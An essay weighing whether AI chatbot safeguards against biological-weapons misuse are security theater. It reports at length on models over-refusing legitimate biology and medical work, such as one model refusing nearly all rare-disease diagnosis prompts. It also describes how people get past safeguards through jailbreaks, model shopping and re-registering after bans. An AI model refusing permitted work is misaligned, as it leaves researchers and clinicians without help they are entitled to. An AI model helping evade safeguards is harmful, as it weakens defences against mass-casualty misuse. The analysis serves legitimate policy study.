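# Are chatbot safeguards against biological weapons misuse security theater?

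## What the safeguards are, and what "security theater" means

Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions. That text includes a great deal of biology, and the knowledge that helps a student or a vaccine researcher could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The companies behind the most capable models therefore train them to decline dangerous biology questions, and several also run software that blocks such questions or their answers. Critics call these measures security theater, a phrase that spread during the American debate over airport screening after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They say that the information is already public, that people get around the blocks, and that anyone can download a model without safeguards. Defenders reply that an imperfect barrier still stops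 or slows some people, and that the models keep getting better at biology.

The dispute concerns model-level safeguards, meaning protections in an AI model or in the service around it. Other protections, such as the checks that some DNA suppliers run on their orders, are separate from chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry association of AI developers, uses "model-level" only for changes to the model itself and "system-level" for filters around it. The Forum argues for layered defense, which combines both with physical controls. Every barrier has weaknesses, so an attacker should have to get past several barriers with different weaknesses.

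### What happens to one biology request

A veterinary student, a vaccine developer and someone who intends harm might all use the same words to ask a chatbot for help planning an experiment on how a virus passes between animals.

The first safeguard is added during training, before anyone uses the model. Developers collect examples of the behavior they want, including refusals of weapons questions, and train the model to imitate them. They then ask people to choose between alternative answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing the kind of answer people preferred. Some developers have another AI system do part of the judging by grading answers against written principles. After this training, the model refuses many dangerous requests, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, the training changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying capability intact.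 Further training can undo the safeguard, and users can get around it with a jailbreak, which is any way of phrasing or structuring requests that gets a model to answer what it should refuse. Some developers also filter weapons-related material out of the training text, but much of that material is useful for vaccine work too, and a model can sometimes infer the missing information from what remains.

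The request also goes through a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that scans text and blocks what it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company, which makes Claude, built one for its Claude Fable 5 model. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block, then develop training data from those rules and train the classifier on it. Classifiers of this kind typically produce a probability that a text is harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more innocent ones (false positives). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very probably harmless. A retuning in August 2026 cut biology blocks by about 85 percent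 in the company's own tests.

The line is hard to draw because so much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the pandemic-preparedness nonprofit SecureBio, describes a test that sorts questions into those a model should refuse to answer for anyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer even though they touch on risky topics. The second group is the reason for trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer blocks.

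If the request passes, the model starts to write, and a classifier can also score the answer before the user sees it. This second check exists because a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. It also adds delay, which is one reason the classifiers have to be small.

Some services reject a blocked request outright. Anthropic uses fallback, which means a less capable model answers the request instead. As of August 2026, that model was Claude Opus 5, and it received blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. A veterinary student still gets help, and so does someone with worse intentions, but only as much as the weaker model can and will give. The safeguard therefore protects only to the extent that the weaker model is less capable in biology or refuses to answer.

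In the last stage, reviewers and software check accounts for patterns over weeks, such as repeated probing, that no single message would reveal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's steps: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the safeguards. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a case that went through all these steps. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic connected the work to a military research institute and banned the accounts. The operator later regained access under new identities.

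So the ban interrupted the operator but did not end the access. It also was not based on proof of a weapons plot. Anthropic reported five biology cases that September, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* notes that the people involved were working scientists and that the company could not say they "intended harm".

Users see little of how these safeguards work. A refusal looks like any other reply. A fallback comes with a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the models' safety documentation by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says Fable 5 now always shows when a classifier has moved someone to the weaker model. The review adds that anyone who uses Fable has to accept that Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. Users don't see the scores, the threshold or the account review until a ban arrives. Outside researchers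 also have a limited view. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, explains that all the layers of a commercial service look like a single block to someone testing it, so the company's researchers could not measure the classifiers separately. People who call the safeguards theater because of the refusals they meet, or who call them effective for the same reason, are therefore judging only the visible part, and almost nobody outside the developers can check the investigations that developers cite.

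Safeguards vary between chatbots. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers and found that refusal rates on questions the models should decline differed by more than 90 percentage points. The sharpest divide is between models that stay on a company's servers and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's supervision. The classifiers, the fallback and the account review run on the developer's side, so they don't apply when someone runs the model on their own hardware. The only safeguards that remain are those built into the model itself: refusal training, which the user can remove with further training, and any gaps in its knowledge left by filtering its training text.

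### Uplift, and who the attacker is

Whether the safeguards protect anyone depends on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the best alternative, usually an internet search. If $p_0$ is an attacker's chance of success with the best alternative and $p_1$ is the chance with an unrestricted model, the uplift is $p_1 - p_0$. For example, if 2 attempts in 100 would succeed with a search engine and 3 in 100 with a chatbot (these figures are invented), the uplift is one percentage point, but it sounds much larger when described as a 50 percent increase. Uplift can also involve more than the chance of success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses it by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an operation.

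Now let $p_g$ be the attacker's chance when the model has its safeguards on. The safeguards remove $p_1 - p_g$, and because the attacker can always go back to the alternative, they can never remove more than the uplift itself. Each of the critics' objections is a claim about one of these terms:

- If the useful information is already public, $p_1$ is barely above $p_0$ and there is nothing to remove.
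- If jailbreaks are easy, $p_g$ climbs back up to $p_1$.
- If a free, unguarded model is just as good, that model becomes the best alternative and $p_0$ rises to meet $p_1$.

The last of these is a form of displacement, in which a blocked person reaches the same goal another way. The formula leaves out people who give up or never start. Safeguards can also work through friction, meaning added time, effort, cost or risk of detection that deters some people without making the act impossible.

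Uplift also varies with the user. A novice has no biology training. A trained actor has relevant training but little support; the usual example is a disgruntled virology postdoc. A state actor is a government program with staff and laboratories. Developers' categories do not quite match these. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the threshold for Anthropic's stricter 2025 protections as covering people with "basic technical backgrounds", which is more background than a novice has.

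The distinction matters because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. Textbooks alone cannot teach a newcomer to handle tiny volumes of liquid without contamination, or to see why a reaction failed. A novice who gets a perfect answer from a chatbot may still be unable to act on it, whereas a trained actor may lack only that information. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. States already have specialists, but Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and argues that frontier models could speed them up.

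The safeguards have not always targeted the same attackers. Anthropic said in a September 2026 report, quoted by the Florida broadcaster WDBO, that the protections on its 2025 models mostly aimed to keep novices from recreating known weapons, because those models were too weak to help an expert much. The company no longer feels able to say its current models are that weak. A safeguard can be worthless against a state and useful against a novice, so anyone who calls safeguards theater has to specify the attacker before the claim can be tested.

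### Three claims in one phrase

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, introduced the term "security theater" in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). He wrote that a countermeasure should give people a feeling of security in addition to the reality, but that some "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in Popik, *Security Theater*). In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he defined the term as measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security. His examples were the guards who look at photo IDs in office lobbies, though nobody has explained what an ID proves, and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after September 11 with no bullets in their guns.

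People who call chatbot safeguards "security theater" can mean that the safeguards do nothing, which is the 2009 definition. This is the most sweeping version of the charge and the easiest to refute, because it is false if refusals stop even one type of attacker who would otherwise have succeeded.

They can also mean that the safeguards do too little to justify the burden they impose. Schneier argues along these lines in a 2018 essay on airport screening, which is in his blog archive, *Entries Tagged "security theater"*. He writes that more onerous procedures can always add a little security, so the question is whether the gain justifies the money, time and inconvenience. The United States was then spending $8 billion a year on its screening agency. For chatbots, much of the burden is over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*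 quotes a bioengineer, Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience of frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". The company also found that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more than test questions with a hidden risk. LatchBio has a stake in the issue because its customers are the people affected by over-refusal, but a filter that generally behaved like that would not be worth using even if it stopped the occasional attacker.

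A different accusation is that the safeguards exist for show. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines security theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His example is the electronic ankle bracelet that sets off an alarm if someone carries a newborn out of a maternity ward. The United States had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, and he thought the bracelets were there mainly to calm mothers. He approved of them because they brought an exaggerated fear closer to the real risk. The alarm does go off, so a measure that exists for show can still work. Sincere measures can also fail, which is why evidence about a company's motives does not settle whether its safeguards protect anyone.

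Motives are hard to judge. Schneier and John Kelsey wrote in 2025 that organizations often need to convince regulators, customers or a jury that they did all they could, and AI companies answer to all three. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 can be interpreted in more than one way. The company knew that blocking nearly all biology would annoy legitimate users, which would be an odd choice if it cared only about appearances. But the block also let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for better safeguards.

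Schneier does not consider every imperfect security measure theater. In 2022 he defended paper vaccine cards, which anyone could forge, because the system could tolerate some cheating. He contrasted them with defenses against catastrophic attacks, which aim to stop every bad actor even if that makes a system harder to use. Biological weapons fall into the second category. That gives developers a reason to accept refusing many harmless requests, but it also makes safeguards that people can get past less satisfactory.

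### The points in dispute

*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay on open-source AI and bioterrorism, asked for two kinds of evidence before anyone restricts a model: that it provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that the lack of this information is what actually holds weapon-makers back. Much of the argument still runs along those lines, with other questions added as the models and the safeguards have changed:

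- Is the biological knowledge that matters for weapons already public, in a form people can use?
- How much does a chatbot add to an internet search when researchers measure it?
- How easily do people bypass the safeguards?
- Do open-weight models and less guarded competitors make one company's blocks pointless?
- Do refusals stop only attackers who would have failed anyway?
- What have suspicious users asked for, and does it matter if the answers were public?
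- Are today's safeguards worth having mainly as preparation for more capable models?

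## The case that the safeguards are security theater

Few critics make the whole case against chatbot safeguards. Most supply one part of it while arguing about something else, such as whether governments should restrict open-weight models or why a chatbot will not help with a vaccine. In its strongest form, the charge has five premises:

1. The information a chatbot could give a weapon-maker is already public.
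2. Anyone determined can get past the block.
3. If one model refuses, another will answer.
4. The people whom the safeguards do stop would have failed anyway.
5. Honest researchers pay the cost.

The first four arguments combine into one about skill. Anyone who could manage months of difficult laboratory work can easily find a scientific paper, reword a refused question or open a different chatbot. On this view, the safeguards stop only people who were never dangerous because they lacked the skill for the laboratory work, and the burden on researchers makes the safeguards harmful.

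### Who holds what

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) defended the premises about public information and failure. They wrote that much, if not all, of the dual-use knowledge a language model offers non-experts is "already available to anyone with above average search capabilities". Making a weapon is harder than finding that information, because pathogens are living organisms that evolve and react to handling. A weapon-maker needs a long period of trial and error to develop the necessary skill, which is a greater barrier than obtaining materials. If weapons were simple to develop, they argued, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. But Lentzos and colleagues were objecting to alarmist headlines and did not call refusals theater. They were also writing about the chatbots of 2024.

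The 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science* checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open-source language models, and concluded that none of them supported the ban. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that no outsider could see. The others went back to a single experiment without a control group, so nobody could tell what the participants would have found without a chatbot. The essay calls this "an illusion of evidence". Critics of chatbot refusals can similarly argue that if nobody has shown that chatbots help weapon-makers, nobody has shown that refusals take any help away. Because this argument rests on missing proof, new experiments can overturn it.

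Some of the strongest testimony that the blocks are easy to get past comes from people who test chatbots for AI companies. One expert compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, thought that the safeguards one company added after his tests were insufficient. These testers found the chatbots' answers alarming, so they would reject the skeptics' first premise, that the answers add nothing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. Their defense therefore relies on that same premise, and a skeptic can fairly ask why they block such answers at all.

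A vaccine researcher's experience illustrates the third premise. The researcher was responding to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines and asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for help. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, but DeepSeek helped design the vaccine's epitopes, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognizes. The researcher is now preparing to test them, and asked what a safeguard has achieved if one model declines and another answers. This is one person's account, and the researcher supports biological safeguards and wants them to work consistently across countries.

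Other critics question developers' motives. In May 2026, pell, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused a chat when asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, and had offered an older model instead. A commenter replied that AI safety is really "about corporate liability". Others say that talk of bioweapons advertises how powerful a product is, or that it builds support for rules that competitors who give their models away could not meet. The suspicion about regulation is at least plausible, since a ban on powerful open models would help companies that keep theirs on their own servers. Such motives could explain why developers keep a useless safeguard, but they are not evidence that it is useless.

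### What each premise proves

The premise about public information is enough on its own to show that the safeguards are theater only if everything a chatbot adds is already public in a form attackers can use. In that case, there is no uplift for the safeguards to remove. Lentzos and colleagues make a weaker claim. It covers only people who search better than average, and only facts, whereas a chatbot can also explain a paper or comment on a failed experiment. To conclude from this claim that the safeguards do nothing, a critic must also argue that people who search badly would fail in the laboratory too.

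On its own, the ease of bypassing safeguards shows only that they do not stop determined people. Some would-be attackers are impatient, or afraid that a strange request will get them reported, and the critic needs the fourth premise to dismiss them as well.

The availability of other models matters only if those models are about as good at biology as the one that refused. Even then, one company's safeguards would do little on their own, but safeguards might still work if every company had them. SecureBio agrees that the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available, but it argues for extending safeguards to all frontier developers. The full paper on its test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), calls switching models after a refusal "model shopping" and proposes a minimum standard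 for those developers.

If the fourth premise held for everyone the safeguards stop, it would be sufficient on its own, because it would almost restate the conclusion. Nobody can observe it directly, so critics infer it from the difficulty of laboratory work and from the other premises. Evidence about who commits mass violence gives it some support. According to Transformer, the average mass shooter in the United States is a lone man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources. The inference is weakest for trained actors. Someone can be good at laboratory work, lack one piece of information, and have no idea how to jailbreak a chatbot. The argument about skill assumes that people who are better at laboratory work are also better at jailbreaking, and there is no strong reason why they should be.

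The cost to researchers says nothing about whether safeguards work. It becomes an argument against them only in combination with an estimate of the benefit. Suppose that attackers make $N$ attempts a year, that a successful attack does harm $L$, and that refusals cost legitimate users $C$ a year. As before, $p_1$ is an attacker's chance of success with an unrestricted model and $p_g$ is the chance with safeguards on. The safeguards are then worth keeping if

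$$N\,(p_1 - p_g)\,L > C.$$

To use invented figures, if there is one attempt a year, the safeguards lower its chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack would do a trillion dollars of harm, the left side comes to 100 million dollars a year. A critic who concedes even a small benefit against a pandemic weapon therefore needs a very large $C$ to justify scrapping the safeguards. A much smaller $C$ can justify narrowing them, because refusals that no attacker would ever have run into add to $C$ and nothing to the left side.

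### The cost to legitimate users

$C$ depends on how often chatbots refuse harmless work. Researchers published several measurements of this in 2026, and their results differ widely, mostly because they asked different questions.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a protein design benchmark, tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts, sending each prompt five times. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of task but use different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The models refused 20 percent of the benign prompts overall, with rates ranging from zero to 91.5 percent across models. Anthropic's four models refused 43.8 percent of them, compared with 12.9 percent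 for the other models. Among the benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused about 10 percent of the requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 percent of the requests to design an enzyme.

Weidener and colleagues also compared successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts, and version 4.7 refused 76.6 percent. All of them already refused every dual-use prompt, so on this test the stricter version inconvenienced more researchers and caught nothing new. To measure how well a model tells the groups apart, they subtract the share of benign prompts it refuses from the share of dual-use prompts it refuses:

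$$J = r_{\text{dual-use}} - r_{\text{benign}}$$

A model that refuses every prompt or none of them scores 0. Opus's score fell from 0.67 in version 4.5 to 0.23 in version 4.7. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score in the group, 0.79, because it refused 82 percent of the dual-use prompts and only 3 percent of the benign ones.

The score is biased in the critics' favor because it treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. One of those prompts asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which is how someone would start work on an antidote. The researchers all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their prompts cover only protein design.

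A second benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), tests AI agents on longer tasks that involve working through data files. It gives the details behind LatchBio's finding that commercial services refuse routine science more readily than hidden hazards. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a danger concealed in the attached data. One routine task asks for molecules that would bind a cobra toxin, much as antivenom research does. One concealed task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file reveals that it is a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the concealed ones. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), which suggests that one mechanism drives both.

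That mechanism appears to be vocabulary. Most refusals came from the company's filter before the model did any work. The filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only 4 percent. So a word like "pathogen" can stop a legitimate study while a hazard inside a data file goes through. This is the best evidence that a safeguard can be annoying and weak at the same time. But the routine tasks, which the team adapted from published studies, were generally rich in terms that set off such filters, and the team wrote the concealed tasks to avoid obvious warning words, so a filter based on vocabulary was bound to do badly. The percentages also don't measure how often working scientists meet a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. Those colleagues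 include Patrick Boyle, the bioengineer who called his daily experience of frontier AI frustrating.

Marshall and colleagues reach a much milder conclusion about ordinary questions. They asked 52 models 144 questions that any model should answer, and most models answered more than 98 percent. Over-refusal was almost entirely limited to Anthropic's most protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent, while the other heavily protected Claude models answered between 86 and 90 percent. The two worst models' wrong refusals were concentrated in "close-to-boundary" themes, which are harmless questions on subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons in general. The team concludes that these models misjudge borderline cases and do not block biology broadly. That is reassuring for a student of plant genetics, but vaccine developers and biodefense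 researchers work on borderline subjects every day, so the refusals fall on people whose work helps protect against outbreaks.

For some models the two results are hard to reconcile:

| Model | Benign protein-design prompts refused | Harmless biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
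| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% |

Some of the gap must come from the prompts, since a request for a complete design protocol is more specific than a general question. That probably does not explain the results for Kimi, which also answered more than 70 percent of the questions that Marshall and colleagues thought a model should refuse. A model's over-refusal rate depends on the questions, so any report of the rate should describe them.

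None of these benchmarks covered Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with nearly all biology blocked. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused a substantial share of questions in six of eight standard medical question sets. It refused 17.4 percent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20 percent of questions about published medical abstracts and 41.5 percent of questions about tissue images. When asked to suggest diagnoses from lists of symptoms in 1,122 rare-disease cases, it refused 99.4 percent. Many of those cases involved children with inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the 1,122 cases.

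When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as the other models. Of the licensing-exam questions it missed, 83 percent were ones that all three of the others got right, so most of its poor score came from refusing easy questions. Removing the medical role from the rare-disease prompt recovered only 9.3 percent of the refused cases. As far as the researchers could tell from the service's records, the refused requests did not fall back to a weaker model, so a developer building medical software on Fable 5 would have received no answer.

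These results predate Anthropic's August retuning and come from a single attempt at each question. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish whether the cause was a biology filter that reached far beyond the weapons-related content Anthropic said it was for, or some other, undisclosed safeguard. Anthropic had reported that its safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that could be true across all users even if a doctor got no useful answers.

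### Scrapping the safeguards or narrowing them

Almost everyone who measured these costs wants better-aimed safeguards, and none proposes removing them all. Wintermute and colleagues describe refusal as one of several layers of defense and argue that an open consumer chatbot should not be held to the same standard as a restricted service for verified scientists. The Lassa researcher says AI models should have biological safeguards. The scientists in SFist's account who worry that tighter limits could slow drug discovery are objecting to additional restrictions. The case for narrower safeguards requires only that they would catch about as many dangerous requests, not that the whole chain of premises about attackers holds, as the case for removing every safeguard does.

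There is some evidence that safeguards can block more dangerous questions without blocking many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 percent of the dangerous questions in Marshall and colleagues' test to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless questions barely changed. Grok's results on the protein prompts also support this. But a model that rarely refuses harmless questions may rarely refuse dangerous ones too. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, and three of the models that almost never refused legitimate research questions refused just one attempt in 75.

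The benchmarks also leave out the main reason a developer might have for a broad block. Anthropic's "safety margin" is meant to catch people who disguise a dangerous request as an innocent one. Marshall and colleagues asked their questions directly and did not try jailbreaks, so a narrow filter that misses disguised requests could score as well on their test as a broad one that stops them. Wintermute and colleagues did test disguised hazards, and the strictest models refused more of those, but also more of the routine work.

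## The case that the safeguards are a real but partial barrier

People who defend the safeguards mostly concede that some users will get past them, but think even a barrier that often fails is worth having because one successful attack could do so much harm. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cut economic output by $13.8 trillion relative to earlier forecasts. A loss that large would raise the yearly benefit in the earlier invented example from $100 million to about $1.4 billion. That figure makes the defenders' case look stronger than it is, because most attacks would do far less harm than a pandemic. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, killed five people.

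People who see a partial barrier here give four arguments that the safeguards lower the risk. Chatbots can teach as well as inform, obstacles deter some people, other protections back up the chatbot's, and blocked requests help investigators find suspicious users. Each argument rests on its own assumptions, so evidence can refute one without refuting the others.

### A chatbot as a tutor

Defenders of the safeguards see a chatbot as a tutor, while critics who say the information is already public treat it as a library. A tutor can help a student work out why her cells died over the weekend, which a textbook on growing cells cannot do. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that typing a question and getting "all the information synthesized" is starkly different from hunting for the pieces alone, probably without success. Anthropic takes the same position in *Why do we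 take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), arguing that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. It argues that a sufficiently advanced model could pick out the reliable information, supply know-how that people rarely write down, and analyze the user's own data on the spot.

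Götting's team built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that are hard even for expert virologists with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the experts. Götting suspects that people call the knowledge it tests tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered pieces of information in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. Lentzos and colleagues think the real obstacle is skill gained through trial and error, but if Götting is right, part of that obstacle is a lack of information, which a chatbot can provide. But the test is written, and explaining why an experiment failed is easier than making it work.

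The argument assumes that a lack of knowledge stops some attackers. It also assumes that refusals deny them a chatbot's tutoring, which is harder to defend. Because biology is dual-use, anyone who expects chatbots to speed up drug research should expect them to speed up weapons research too, which supports the case for safeguards. But an attacker could also get much of that help by asking ordinary questions that no sensible filter would block. The uplift would then be real, but refusals would remove little of it.

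OpenAI responds by withholding some of the tutoring. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company says it trains its models to give the general public high-level insights on dual-use topics, without enough detail for a novice to misuse. It considers step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments risky in the wrong hands. The policy follows from the tutoring argument, but it also denies this help to honest users.

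Experiments could refute the argument. If people with an unrestricted model did no better in a real laboratory than people with a search engine, refusals would have no tutoring effect to suppress. One trial of 153 novices, which Transformer reported in early 2026, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. That counts against the argument as it applies to novices using those models, but it does not settle the matter for trained people or newer models. If people using a guarded model did as well as people using an unguarded one, that would defeat only the case for refusals.

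If the argument is right, refusals matter more as models improve, because the chance of success with an unrestricted model, $p_1$, goes up, while the chance with the best alternative, $p_0$, goes up only if search engines and freely available models also improve. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. A filter that blocked the same share of requests would therefore prevent more harm on Fable 5 than on a 2024 chatbot, but each request it missed would also lead to more harm. Defenders of safeguards can concede that refusals on the 2024 models achieved almost nothing and still want them now.

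### Delay, effort and the risk of getting caught

Safeguards stop or delay some people who could get past them. Some give up after a refusal, some lose weeks, and some never ask because they fear the company will report them. Biosecurity proposals for AI companies stress this fear. They predict that people who know a company may log and report their conversations will sometimes stay away or settle for a weaker model, and they describe both outcomes as benefits.

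Anthropic's risk report gives a more detailed version of the argument. The company expects a biological weapons project to take months, and it thinks a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or longer, so a jailbreak that works only for an afternoon would not be enough. Such a person needs what the company calls a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any question in the field, and it must not make the answers worse. A jailbreak that makes the model vaguer or less accurate may be worse than useless to novices, who are badly placed to notice the errors. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks do degrade the model, often severely, although it describes its testing of this as limited.

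Anthropic also says the reasoning could fail if someone extracts a detailed plan in one session and carries it out without further help. The company considers this less likely to succeed than months of assistance but says it has no confident view. Its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, but the company is less sure how much they would reduce the risk in that case. A trained actor who lacks a single piece of information poses the same problem, because one leaked answer might be enough.

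Friction also depends on the attacker being unable to get equally good help elsewhere. According to Singh, the operator in the chikungunya case reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically passed rejected prompts to more permissive models, so a refusal added almost no effort. The friction argument would fail if most blocked users got equivalent help elsewhere within minutes and fear kept nobody from asking. Evidence of this is hard to collect because a developer can see what people do after a refusal on its own service but not on other services.

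### One barrier among several

Götting calls himself "a big believer in the Swiss cheese model", which compares layers of defense to slices of cheese that each have holes. On this view, refusals don't have to be good enough on their own, so critics who show that people can bypass a chatbot's refusals still have to show that the remaining layers would not stop the attacker.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic admits that "no classifier is perfect" and lists its other layers of defense. The company reviews conversations after the fact, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and hires firms to search public forums and black markets for them. When a new jailbreak turns up, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. Other layers of defense have nothing to do with chatbots. OpenAI wants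 better screening of synthetic DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers can strengthen society's defenses through measures such as information sharing and reporting.

Some defenders demand much more than a partial barrier. Johannes Heidecke, a head of safety at OpenAI, told Axios that "near perfection" was necessary (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025), and Futurism quotes him as saying that even 99 percent performance would not be sufficient. He added that human monitoring and enforcement must catch the harmful uses that automated detection misses, so his standard makes most sense as a very high target for all the layers of defense together. If he meant refusals alone, every published jailbreak would prove the critics right. His standard also fits Schneier's point that defenses against catastrophic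 attacks have less room for error than paper vaccine cards.

The next barrier, screening of DNA orders, may be weak. Transformer reported in early 2026 that no US rule required DNA suppliers to screen their orders. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that did, but President Trump rescinded the order, and his administration missed its own deadline for a replacement. Two senators had just introduced a bill to require screening. The physician Céline Gounder wrote in September 2026, in *Anthropic report*, that Anthropic had blocked worrying chats voluntarily, with no legal guardrails behind its decision. Weak protections elsewhere make a chatbot's refusals more valuable, because fewer other barriers would stop the same person, but they also make it more dangerous to treat those refusals as enough.

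The layers argument assumes that different barriers fail for different reasons. It would be much weaker if the people who can jailbreak a chatbot could also get past all the other barriers, which is close to what the critics' argument about skill implies. It would also be weaker if a jailbroken model could help an attacker past the next barrier. Anthropic tested for one version of this when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, no model could reliably design DNA that both worked and evaded the screening of DNA orders. That supports the argument for now, though a more capable model could succeed.

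### Blocked requests as leads

A block also alerts the developer to the request. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers an automated review, followed by human review if necessary. The company can then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. At Google DeepMind, Dawn Bloxwich's team investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. The article adds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all monitor accounts and vet users for trusted access.

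This argument can survive a leaky filter. Suppose that a classifier catches each dangerous request with probability $c$ and that an attacker makes $n$ of them. If the catches are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

A hypothetical classifier that catches only 1 request in 20 would still have a 92 percent chance of flagging someone who makes 50. A filter that is nearly useless for withholding information could therefore be good at identifying people who make many requests, as they would in the long projects that Anthropic expects.

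The detection argument is weakest where it assumes that the classifier has an independent chance of catching each request. A universal jailbreak that hides one request from the classifier will probably hide the other 49. To find the person using it, the company has to examine conversations afterwards with slower and better tools. Anthropic called this "an important backstop" in its 2025 report, but said in its 2026 risk report that it had de-emphasized such monitoring because the results were not actionable enough to prioritize. Anthropic still investigates accounts, and its September 2026 cases came from those investigations. But the change makes the detection argument weaker when applied to people with the best jailbreaks, whom Anthropic worries about most.

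Detection is also a reason to monitor conversations, but it does not by itself justify refusing requests. A company could run a classifier silently, flag a conversation for human review and still let the model answer. Defenders need one of the other three arguments to justify withholding the answer.

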